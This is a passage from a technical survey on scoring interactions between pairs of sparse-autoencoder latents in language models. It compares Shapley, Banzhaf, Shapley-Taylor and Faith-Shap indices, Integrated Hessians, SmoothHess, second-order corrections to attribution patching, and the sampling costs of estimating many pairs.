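Researchers usually justify an index with a list of axioms, which are conditions that its scores should meet in every game. The standard list has four axioms. Sarpong and Commey describe choosing an attribution method as choosing which axioms to keep.

Linearity means that when a readout is the sum of two other readouts, its scores are the sums of their scores. A pair's score for a logit difference is therefore its score for the right answer's logit minus its score for the wrong answer's logit. Symmetry gives the same scores to two players that have the same effect in every coalition. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to every pair that includes a player with no effect on any coalition. Efficiency requires the scores of single players and pairs to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the change in output from the empty to the full coalition.

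Only the Shapley value meets all four axioms for single players, but many indices meet them for pairs, so each index needs a further rule to distinguish it from the others.

| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency across singles and pairs | Further rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Yes | No | A pair's score is the change in one player's Shapley value when the other is always present instead of always absent |
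| Banzhaf interaction | Yes | No | The same rule applied to Banzhaf values |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Yes | A pure interaction adds nothing to smaller sets below the highest order |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | The scores solve a weighted least-squares fit to the game |

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. Its single scores are the Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output, so including the pair scores makes the total differ from the output unless the pair scores sum to zero. According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), Grabisch and Roubens required efficiency only of single scores. A simple correction is to subtract half of each latent's pair scores from its Shapley value. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists a general version of this correction under the name n-Shapley Values.

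Banzhaf's scores for single latents need not add up to the output, but its interaction scores add when players are merged. If the experimenter merges two latents into one player, that player's score with a third latent equals the sum of the two latents' original scores with it. *Faith-Shap* calls this property generalized 2-efficiency, and the Shapley interaction index lacks it. It makes the effect of regrouping players predictable, which is useful for dictionaries in which several latents represent one concept and for games that merge a latent's occurrences at several token positions.

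*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that Shapley-Taylor remains efficient even if some orders of adding the players are more likely than others. For example, an experimenter could always add latents from early layers before those from later layers. The scores would still add up to the output, but the method would no longer treat the players symmetrically.

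### A game that needs four latents

Suppose that the output is 1 when four latents are all present and 0 for each of the 15 other coalitions. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient is a(N) = 1. Any pair has four backgrounds, formed from the other two latents k and l:

- with neither k nor l present, the mixed difference is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0;
- with only k or only l present, it is again 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0;
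- with both present, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

A pair's score is therefore the weight the index gives to the last background. With K = 4 and s = 2, the formulas give 2!0!/3! = 1/3 for the Shapley interaction index, 1/2² = 1/4 for Banzhaf, 2 × 2!1!/4! = 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor, and 6 × 3!1!/5! = 3/10 for Faith-Shap.

| Index | Each latent | Each pair | Sum over 4 latents | Sum over 6 pairs | Total |
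|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

Only the last two indices have scores that add up to the output of 1. The Shapley values alone also add up to 1, but including the Shapley interaction scores brings the total to 3.

In this game, the output is zero when only two or three latents are kept, so no pair has an effect of its own. Every index still gives each pair a positive score, because two latents interact when the other two are present, and the index averages this case with the rest. A different game, which adds ¼ to the output for every pair present, has the same Banzhaf pair scores, even though it outputs ¼ for two latents and ¾ for three instead of zero. Pair scores alone therefore cannot distinguish a four-way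 interaction from six pairwise ones.

Faith-Shap gives each latent a score of −1/5, although adding a latent never lowers the output. The negative score offsets part of the positive pair scores, so it makes sense as a coefficient in a formula but not as the effect of a latent. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* criticizes the corrected version of the Shapley interaction index because it can give single features scores with the wrong sign. The corrected version gives each latent −1/4 here, and the same criticism applies to Faith-Shap.

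Shapley-Taylor has a different weakness, which is that it scores redundancy among four latents more strongly than a partnership among them. In the opposite game, where any one of the four latents is enough, a pair's mixed difference is −1 on the empty background and zero on the others. Three of the indices give each pair the negative of its score in the original game. Shapley-Taylor gives −1/2, three times the size of its 1/6 in the original game, because it puts half of its weight on the empty background.

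*Faith-Shap* gives an example in which this weighting reverses the sign. A team of 11 produces nothing with fewer than two members. Otherwise it produces 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for each pair. Two people therefore have a mixed difference of −0.1 whenever at least two others are present. With nobody else present (the empty background), it is +1.9, because the two together make the work possible, and with one other person it is −1.1. Shapley-Taylor scores each pair at +0.1 and the Shapley interaction index at 0, while Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.113. The example was designed to favor Faith-Shap, but the problem is relevant to latents. In an ablation game, the empty background has all the other selected latents removed, and the activation may be least natural there. In a steering game, the empty background is the unmodified model, so the same weighting emphasizes small departures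 from normal behavior, which may be an advantage.

### Pair scores as regression coefficients

Interaction scores can also come from a regression. The experimenter records v(S) for many coalitions and fits a formula with a constant, a term for each latent and a term for each pair. The pair coefficients are the interaction scores, and they depend on how often each coalition appears in the data.

Suppose that every coalition is equally likely. Let uᵢ be +1 when latent i is present and −1 when it is absent. Each uᵢ is then an independent coin toss, and different products, such as uᵢ, uᵢuⱼ and uᵢuⱼuₖ, are uncorrelated. Least squares gives an uncorrelated term the same coefficient as if it were the only term in the formula. For uᵢuⱼ, that coefficient is the average of v(S)uᵢuⱼ. On a fixed background S, averaging over the four combinations of i and j gives

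¼[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)] = ¼Δᵢⱼv(S)

and averaging over backgrounds gives a quarter of the Banzhaf score. If the formula instead uses variables xᵢ that are 1 for present and 0 for absent, then uᵢ = 2xᵢ − 1, and the product uᵢuⱼ contains 4xᵢxⱼ. The factor of 4 cancels the quarter, so the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is exactly the pair's Banzhaf score.

With the variables xᵢ, this equality holds only for the highest order in the formula. In the four-latent game, a latent's coefficient is its Banzhaf value of 1/8 in a fit without pairs, but −1/4 when pairs are included. *Faith-Shap* uses the name Faith-Banzhaf for the full set of coefficients from the uniform fit. Marichal and Mathonet (2012) show in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* that the leading coefficients are still Banzhaf scores when the formula uses only some of the players, so the experimenter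 can leave some latents out.

For the four-latent game, the best pairwise formula under uniform sampling is 3/16 − (number of latents)/4 + (number of pairs)/4. The table compares its predictions with those from adding up the Faith-Shap or Shapley-Taylor scores.

| Latents present | Actual output | Uniform fit | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.20 | 0 |
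| 2 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error over 16 coalitions | | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.073 |

The uniform fit necessarily has the smallest average error, but it underestimates the output of the one coalition where the output isn't zero. Faith-Shap exactly matches the outputs with all features removed and with all features kept, but its average error is nearly twice as large. The Shapley-Taylor scores predict worse than a constant equal to the average output, which would have an error of 0.059.

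Independent sampling also allows a division of the output's variance. Because the products of the uᵢ are uncorrelated, the variance V is the sum of their squared coefficients, and each pair accounts for a separate share:

share of pair {i, j} = (Banzhaf score)² / (16V)

In the four-latent game, V is 15/256 and each pair accounts for 1/15 of it. Single latents account for 4/15 in total, pairs for 6/15, and larger groups for 5/15. Ma and colleagues call the share of V that the best formula of a given order leaves unexplained the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). In this game, the SAR is 11/15 for a formula with single latents only and 1/3 for one that includes pairs. In the game that adds ¼ for every pair, the SAR is zero once pairs are included, so it distinguishes the two games even though their Banzhaf pair scores are identical. The pairs' share of 6/15 is not evidence of purely pairwise effects,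 because it comes from the same averages over backgrounds as the Banzhaf scores.

The division also works for other keep probabilities, as long as the experimenter keeps or removes each latent independently. The pair coefficient is then the expected mixed difference at that probability. In the four-latent game it is p², which is 0.25 at p = ½ and 0.56 at p = ¾.

Faith-Shap comes from a regression that gives a coalition of s players a weight proportional to

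(K − 1) / [C(K, s) · s · (K − s)]

where C(K, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match them exactly. Without the pair terms, the same regression yields the Shapley values. The weighting favors very small and very large coalitions, and this makes the players' presence correlated. With 16 players, leaving aside the empty and full coalitions, each latent is present with probability 0.50, but the probability rises to about 0.70 if another given latent is present. The pair terms are then correlated with one another. The coefficient of one pair depends on which other pairs are in the formula, and no separate share of the variance belongs to it. Ma and colleagues give this loss of uncorrelated terms as the reason why their variance shares don't carry over to Shapley weighting.

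### Matching the index to the purpose

Dividing an output among single latents and pairs requires an efficient index. Faith-Shap is the better default for an ablation game, because it uses backgrounds of all sizes and gives little weight to the least natural ones. Its single-latent scores should be read only alongside its pair scores. Shapley-Taylor is preferable when a latent's score should equal the effect of that latent by itself, especially in steering games.

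A least-squares fit is the natural choice for predicting the results of untested coalitions, with coalitions sampled the same way as those to be predicted. Uniform sampling suits predictions over all subsets and gives Banzhaf pair scores. If the planned interventions remove only one or two of 16 latents, keeping each latent with a probability near 0.9 is more suitable. Ma and colleagues used uniform sampling for their main tests, and adding pair terms improved the ranking of unseen coalitions in all 18 combinations of model and task.

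The Shapley interaction index is harder to recommend for either purpose, because its scores don't add up to the output and don't minimize prediction error. It is still a reasonable summary of how much one latent's Shapley value depends on another, as long as nobody adds the pair scores together. Whichever index the experimenter chooses, reporting the pair's mixed difference in the intact model is also useful and takes only four runs. In the four-latent game that difference is 1, while the four indices range from 1/6 to 1/3.

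## Using second derivatives: Integrated Hessians and related methods

The indices based on keeping and removing features need the model's output for many coalitions. Second derivatives can also score pairs, because they measure how the effect of one latent changes as another varies. A second derivative at a single point describes only the effect of small changes, but removing a latent is a large change. Integrated Hessians therefore averages second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

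### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

An Integrated Gradients score φᵢ(x) is itself a function of the input. Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to this function, which measures how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ(x))

Let δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ′ be the change in feature i from the baseline, and let ∂ᵢf be the derivative of f with respect to feature i. At any point y, the first score is

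φᵢ(y) = (yᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + t(y − x′)) dt

For a different feature j, only the integral depends on yⱼ, and the chain rule adds a factor of t:

∂φᵢ/∂yⱼ = (yᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ t ∂ᵢⱼf(x′ + t(y − x′)) dt

The second application evaluates this derivative at the points y = x′ + sδ, where yᵢ − xᵢ′ equals sδᵢ. It then multiplies by δⱼ and integrates over s:

Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st ∂ᵢⱼf(x′ + stδ) ds dt

For a feature with itself, yᵢ also appears in front of the integral, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

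Γᵢᵢ = δᵢ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + stδ) ds dt + δᵢ² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st ∂ᵢᵢf(x′ + stδ) ds dt

The variables s and t enter only through their product u = st, so the double integral for a pair reduces to a single one:

Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹ (−u ln u) ∂ᵢⱼf(x′ + uδ) du

In this form, each point on the path is weighted by −u ln u. This weight is zero at the baseline and at the actual input, peaks at u ≈ 0.37, and integrates to ¼. About 60% of the total weight falls on the half of the path closer to the baseline.

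The sum rule follows from the one for Integrated Gradients. Since φᵢ is zero at the baseline, distributing φᵢ(x) over all features gives Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ = φᵢ(x), and adding up these rows gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ = f(x) − f(x′)

For a function with continuous second derivatives, Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ, so each pair of features contributes 2Γᵢⱼ to the sum. The self-term Γᵢᵢ is a feature's first-order score minus its interactions with all other features. In a sentiment model that Janizek and colleagues examined, for example, "painfully" had a large positive interaction with "funny". A single score for "painfully" would have combined this interaction with the word's own effect.

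Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, reach the same formulas by treating attribution as an operator Aᵢ that turns one function into another. A pair's score is AᵢAⱼf, and a triple's is AᵢAⱼAₖf. Each operator is linear, so their composition is too, and the pair scores satisfy the linearity axiom. In an additive model f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the score of every pair of different features is zero, and each self-term equals fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ′). Butler and colleagues also show that summing the pair scores over one index recovers the first-order scores, so an experimenter can compare these sums with first-order scores computed separately.

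### The same method for latents

Nothing in the derivation requires the features to be words or pixels. For a set of chosen latents, the activation is h(z) = h⁰ + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, where h⁰ holds the fixed remainder and dᵢ is a decoder direction. Let g be the readout as a function of the activation, and let H(h) be its Hessian, the matrix of all its second derivatives. By the chain rule,

∂²g(h(z))/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = dᵢᵀ H(h) dⱼ

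The decoder directions multiply the Hessian on both sides. The result is large when moving the activation along dⱼ changes the slope of the readout along dᵢ. With replacement values rᵢ, the score of a pair of latents is

Γᵢⱼ = (zᵢ − rᵢ)(zⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹ (−u ln u) dᵢᵀ H(hᵤ) dⱼ du

where hᵤ is the activation when every chosen latent k has the value rₖ + u(zₖ − rₖ). If the rest of the network is affine, H is zero and no pair interacts, in line with the result for mixed differences.

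For an activation with 4,096 dimensions, the matrix H has almost 17 million entries, but the formula requires only the Hessian-vector product Hdⱼ. Software computes this by taking the gradient, taking its dot product with dⱼ and differentiating the result. The dot product of Hdⱼ with each of the other decoder directions then gives all the second derivatives that involve latent j.

A zero baseline gives a score of zero to every pair that includes an inactive latent, as in a coalition game. When no baseline is an obvious choice, Janizek and colleagues average the scores over several baselines from the training data. For latents, the equivalent is to average over activations from several reference prompts.

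Sarpong and Commey treat the path as a separate choice from the baseline. The straight path scales all the chosen latents together, so at u = 0.37 with a zero baseline, each latent has 37% of its usual activation. A coalition game never uses such intermediate values. Some SAEs never produce them either, since they set any activation below a threshold to zero. The score therefore depends partly on how the network responds to combinations of activations that it may never receive.

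### How the method divides a product

The simplest interaction is f = z₁z₂ with a baseline of zero. Its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so Γ₁₂ = z₁z₂ × ¼, and Γ₂₁ is the same. For latent 1 with itself, the second derivative is zero, but the first-order term is

Γ₁₁ = z₁ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st z₂ ds dt = z₁z₂/4

All four entries of the matrix are z₁z₂/4, so half of the effect goes to the self-terms, although neither latent has any effect without the other. Shapley-Taylor, like the other three coalition indices, assigns the whole product to the pair, because the mixed difference is z₁z₂.

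The table lists each method's scores on smooth versions of three on/off games, with both latents equal to 1. The Integrated Hessians score for the pair is the sum of its two entries, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁.

| Function | Integrated Hessians, each latent | Integrated Hessians, pair | Shapley-Taylor, each latent | Shapley-Taylor, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: z₁z₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| OR: z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1 | −1 |
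| Exactly one: z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ | 1/2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

In the last row, both Integrated Gradients scores are zero, but Integrated Hessians gives each latent a positive effect and the pair a negative interaction, which cancel out. Janizek and colleagues found the same negative interaction in a network trained on this function. However, the positive effect given to each latent is only half of the effect that latent has alone.

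Integrated Hessians is not in general a gradient-based approximation to Shapley-Taylor, although both methods divide f(x) − f(x′) among single features and pairs. Their scores differ for the product, and because all the integrals in that example are exact, more computation would not bring the scores closer. Some methods for single features do approximate one another. For example, Sarpong and Commey mention that DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through a network layer by layer, converges to Integrated Gradients for small changes in the input.

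Multiplying Γ₁₂ by 4 would correct all three rows of the table, but other functions need different factors. For a product of powers, each application of Integrated Gradients gives a latent a share equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. With f = z₁z₂³ and both latents equal to 1, Γ₁₂ is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, so the correct factor would be 16/3. With f = z₁z₂z₃, each of the nine entries is 1/9 of the product, so each pair gets 2/9 in total, compared with 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor. Extending the method to triples, as Butler and colleagues do, gives the triple only 2/9 of the product, because each of the 27 ordered combinations gets 1/27 and only six contain all three latents.

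The difference comes from where each method samples the function. For two latents with all others at the baseline, the mixed difference is the second derivative averaged over a whole rectangle and multiplied by both changes:

Δ₁₂v(∅) = δ₁δ₂ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂₁₂f(x₁′ + aδ₁, x₂′ + bδ₂) da db

Integrated Hessians uses only the points on the diagonal of this rectangle, where a = b, and weights them unequally. When the game has more than two latents, moving along the diagonal also moves all the others from their baselines. If a pair of latents matters mainly when one is present and the other is absent, its curvature lies away from the diagonal, and the method can miss it.

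### Why ReLU hides interactions

A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks between the linear pieces, where they don't exist. For example, when z₁ = z₂ = 1 in the earlier AND neuron, ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), the ReLU's input is 1, and for small changes the neuron's output is z₁ + z₂ − 1. The mixed second derivative is therefore 0, even though the mixed difference is 1.

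Integrating along the path does not help, because the second derivative is zero at every sampled point. The pair's score is therefore zero, and the first-order parts of the two self-terms add up to only about 0.31, although the output rose by 1. This shortfall violates the sum rule and so reveals the error. Computing the self-terms directly is safer than calculating them by subtraction, Γᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ Γᵢⱼ, which makes the total correct by construction and hides the error.

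Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth curve:

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

The curve gets closer to ReLU as β increases. Its second derivative is a narrow bump around zero with a total area of 1, so the path integral now includes the kink's contribution. For the AND neuron, Γ₁₂ is about 0.169 at β = 10 and approaches (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173 as β grows. The two entries sum to about 0.35, still well below the mixed difference of 1. The network needs no retraining, and Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the replacement barely changes its outputs and first-order scores. A sharper curve needs more points on the path because its bump is narrower. For a network with one layer, their upper bound on the number of points grows with the square of β.

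Smoothing a ReLU does little to reveal an interaction if the integration path never crosses the kink. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z₁ − z₂ − 0.5), so that latent 2 suppresses latent 1. At z₁ = z₂ = 1 the output is 0, and removing latent 2 raises it to 0.5. The mixed difference is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = −0.5. Along the straight path the two latents are always equal, so the neuron's input stays at −0.5, its output stays at 0, and Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both latents. With softplus at β = 10, Γ₁₂ is only −0.017, and it shrinks towards zero as β grows. Checking the sum rule doesn't expose the problem, because the output is zero at both ends of the path.

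Many transformers use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. Their second derivatives are defined everywhere, but estimates based on the derivative at one point can still be inaccurate for large changes. If two latents each add 5 to the input of a GELU neuron with a bias of −5, the mixed difference is almost exactly 5. Multiplying the second derivative at the intact activation by both changes gives an estimate of about −0.0009. A single Hessian at the intact activation is therefore a poor substitute for removing the latents, whether or not the network is smooth.

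### Smoothing the output instead of each neuron

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, leave the network unchanged and smooth its output. They define a new function as the average output when random Gaussian noise ε with covariance Σ is added to the input:

f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

This function has second derivatives everywhere, even if f is a ReLU network. Averaging the network's own Hessians over the noisy inputs would still give zero. Torop and colleagues instead extend a result from statistics, Stein's lemma, to show that

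∇²f̃(x) = E[Σ⁻¹ ε ∇f(x + ε)ᵀ]

To estimate the right-hand side, one draws a noise vector, computes the gradient at the noisy input, takes their outer product, and averages over many draws. Averaging the resulting matrix with its transpose makes it symmetric. The method needs only first derivatives. It works because the gradient changes across a kink, so noise vectors that cross the kink have, on average, different gradients from those that don't.

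The noise level determines which kinks affect the result. For the AND neuron, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each latent, the mixed second derivative of the smoothed output is about 0.21. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is practically zero because the noise almost never reaches the kink. Because the noise moves the two latents independently, it also reaches points off the diagonal to which Integrated Hessians is limited. For the neuron in which latent 2 suppresses latent 1, SmoothHess gives about −0.44 at a standard deviation of 0.5, while Integrated Hessians finds almost no interaction.

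Torop and colleagues compared the two kinds of smoothing on a six-layer ReLU network with two inputs. They trained it to memorize a function whose mixed second derivative is 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant of the plane. At the point where the quadrants meet, a method that weights all sides equally should return the average, 2.5. SmoothHess stayed close to 2.5 for noise variances from about 0.003 to 1 and became erratic only at lower values. As β varied from 0.1 to 10,000, the softplus estimate passed through 2.5 only briefly, at a β between 100 and about 3,200. They attribute this to softplus smoothing every internal neuron, which affects the output unevenly. The test favors SmoothHess because Gaussian noise is symmetric by design, but it does show that softplus estimates can depend heavily on β. Torop and colleagues also report that SmoothHess captured interactions better on three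 image-classification datasets.

SmoothHess has no baseline, and its scores don't add up to the output. It measures how latents interact for changes of a certain size around the current activation, not how much of the output depends on both latents being present. For a fixed standard deviation per dimension, the noise vector also gets longer as the number of dimensions grows. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 768 dimensions, its typical length is about 2.8. To study a few latents, it makes sense to add noise only to their activations, on a scale comparable to their normal values.

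### Second-order corrections for single components

Second derivatives also appear in recent work on attribution patching, the approximation that multiplies a gradient by the change in an internal unit. Let M be the readout, a the activation of one component, and a + δ its activation on a contrasting prompt. The exact effect of the replacement is M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as ∇M·δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

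M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Computing δᵀHδ for the correction takes one Hessian-vector product. If the change δ is large, this correction can overshoot, so a second version splits δ into K equal steps and corrects the estimate at each step. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

Their main experiments measure the effects of attention heads on the log probability of the right answer. The table gives the average error over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, described earlier, the model has to choose the right one of two names.

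| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on names in two of the three models, but in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubles the error. On factual prompts, where Zhang and Wang replaced one token with a random one, the correction removes only a small part of the error, and further steps barely help.

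The correction made a large difference for one head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated words. The head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang also found that the relevant curvature comes from the whole network downstream of the component. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

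Zhang and Wang compare their correction with Integrated Hessians and report lower errors on all nine tasks where they could run both. They explain that Integrated Hessians gives δᵀHδ a weight of ¼, when an accurate correction needs ½. The terms with second derivatives do have a total weight of ¼, but the first-order part of the self-terms contributes the other ¼, because the gradient changes along the path. With both parts included, the scores add up to the exact effect, as the sum rule requires. Judging by the weight of ¼, their baseline appears to leave out the first-order contribution, so the comparison doesn't show that the full method misestimates the total.

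Guided-AP, the main method in Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), does not use second derivatives. On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors tend to have the same sign for many components, so the errors measured in a small sample can be used to correct the other estimates. Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements per layer. The first 64 include components with small estimated effects as well as large ones, and the method uses the median error in this sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured component. The other 192 are of the remaining components with the largest estimated effects.

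The tests covered the 14,336 MLP neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. The method's average error was 17% lower on names, 26% lower on facts and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement than that of exact measurements alone given the same time. On a subset of the names prompts, its total error was 0.95% of the total effect, compared with 1.47% for attribution patching and 1.31% for the five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons. Guided-AP took 2.7 seconds per layer, and the five-step correction took 169 seconds.

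A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. This reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues link the failure to having mostly sampled components with large estimated effects.

### Why a corrected single effect is not a pair score

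Both corrections estimate what happens when one component changes. An interaction appears only when two change together. Expanding the readout to second order for changes δᵢ and δⱼ in two components gives

M(a + δᵢ + δⱼ) ≈ M(a) + ∇ᵢM·δᵢ + ∇ⱼM·δⱼ + ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ δⱼᵀHⱼⱼδⱼ + δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Subtracting the two single effects cancels the terms with Hᵢᵢ and Hⱼⱼ, which Zhang and Wang use for their correction, and leaves only the last term. For two latents removed from the same activation, the last term is zᵢzⱼdᵢᵀHdⱼ, while the correction for latent i alone is ½zᵢ²dᵢᵀHdᵢ.

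Correcting the linear estimate of a single latent's effect doesn't measure its interactions with other latents. In f = z₁z₂, the whole output is an interaction, but changing either latent alone has an exactly linear effect, so the estimate needs no correction. In f = z₁² + z₂², both single effects need a correction, although the latents don't interact. Zhang and Wang make the same distinction, noting that changing several components jointly adds terms such as δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which their method doesn't compute.

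This also limits what we can conclude from their test on SAE latents. In two layers of GPT-2 small, they measured about 2,500 latents per layer on the names task, and the correction reduced the average error by 82% in one layer and 86% in the other. The uncorrected estimates already correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher, so the effect of changing one latent was close to linear. Pairs of these latents could still interact strongly, as z₁ and z₂ do in the product z₁z₂.

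*HETA* (2026), short for Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution, is also a single-feature method. It uses second derivatives to score the tokens in a language model's prompt, but it gives each token one score instead of scoring pairs of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the pairwise terms are not negligible. For each attention head in Qwen3-8B on the names task, they divided the combined size of its interactions with all other heads (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the size of its own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152, though much of this increase comes from adding more pairs. Dividing these medians by the square root of the number of other heads gives about 1.0 and 2.3, so a head's typical interaction with one other head was at least as large as its own curvature. These are local second derivatives at the original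 prompt, and they concern heads in different layers, so the ratios may differ for latents or for complete removals.

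## Estimating many pairs at an affordable cost

A dictionary with 16,384 latents has 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 pairs, or about 134 million. Only a small share of the latents are active on any one token, but even 100 active latents form 4,950 pairs. Measuring every pair's mixed difference in the intact model takes one run with nothing removed, 100 runs with one latent removed and 4,950 runs with two removed, for a total of 5,051 runs per prompt. An exact index uses every background, so it needs 2ᴷ runs for K latents, which is 65,536 runs for 16 latents and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100.

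Each run can take much less compute than a full pass through the model. Removing latents in one layer leaves activations in earlier layers unchanged, and in a left-to-right model, removing them at the last token leaves activations at all earlier tokens unchanged. The experimenter can store those activations and recompute only the later layers for one token, with many coalitions in one batch. The number of runs can still be large. Ma and colleagues ran 384 coalitions for each of 1,000 prompts in 18 combinations of model and task, about 6.9 million runs in total, with only 16 latents per prompt.

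### Sampling the backgrounds

The indices are averages over backgrounds, so a random sample of backgrounds can estimate them. Permutation sampling does this for the Shapley interaction index. The experimenter shuffles the players, adds them one at a time and records the output after each step. Suppose i and j are adjacent in this order and S is the set of players before them. The recorded outputs include v(S), v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {i, j}), so one extra run for v(S ∪ {j}) completes the mixed difference. Shuffling gives every background the weight the index requires.

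An order of 16 latents has 15 neighboring pairs and takes 30 new runs, since all orders share the runs for the empty and full coalitions. A given pair are neighbors in one of every eight orders on average, so measuring an average of one background per pair takes about 240 runs. With 100 latents, it takes about 9,900. One background is rarely enough, and halving the error takes four times as many runs.

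In permutation sampling, each run contributes to at most three pairs, but an estimator for Banzhaf scores can use every run for every pair. As the earlier regression formula implies, the experimenter can run uniformly sampled coalitions and, for each pair, give v(S) a plus sign if the two latents are both present or both absent and a minus sign if only one is present. The score is four times the average of these signed values. *SHAP-IQ* extends this reuse of samples to other indices.

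The drawback is noise. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the noise variance grows with the square of the output's size. If a logit difference is about 5 in every coalition, 256 runs give a standard error of 4 × 5/√256 = 1.25, even if no latent has any effect. Subtracting the average output first removes this part of the noise. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the remaining standard error is about 0.25, which is still too large for a typical SAE game. If the 120 pairs of 16 latents together account for 4% of the variance, a typical pair score is only about 0.07.

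*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and Hüllermeier, 2024) is an open-source Python package that estimates Shapley values and interactions of any order. It isn't tied to one kind of model, so the game can be a function that takes a set of latents and returns the readout. It also includes 11 applications with precomputed games and known scores, so users can measure an estimator's error before relying on it.

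### Fitting all pairs at once

Regression on random coalitions also uses every run for every pair, but it estimates the effects of single latents at the same time, so those effects no longer add noise to the pair scores. *Faith-Shap* lists more efficient estimation as one advantage of defining an index through regression. Ordinary least squares needs more runs than coefficients, and a pairwise model of K latents has 1 + K + K(K − 1)/2 coefficients. That is 137 for 16 latents, compared with 17 for a first-order model, and 5,051 for 100 latents.

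To find out how many more are needed, Ma and colleagues fitted pairwise models for 16 latents to between 160 and 256 coalitions and tested every model on the same 128 unseen coalitions. Rank fidelity is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, where 1 is perfect. The last column comes from a textbook formula, explained below.

| Coalitions used for fitting | Condition number | Unexplained share of variance | Rank fidelity | Settings where pairs improved the ranking | Expected inflation of the error |
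|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 580 | 0.0307 | 0.978 | 9 of 18 | 7.2 |
| 192 | 134 | 0.0152 | 0.989 | 17 of 18 | 3.5 |
| 224 | 65 | 0.0110 | 0.992 | 18 of 18 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 41 | 0.0092 | 0.993 | 18 of 18 | 2.2 |

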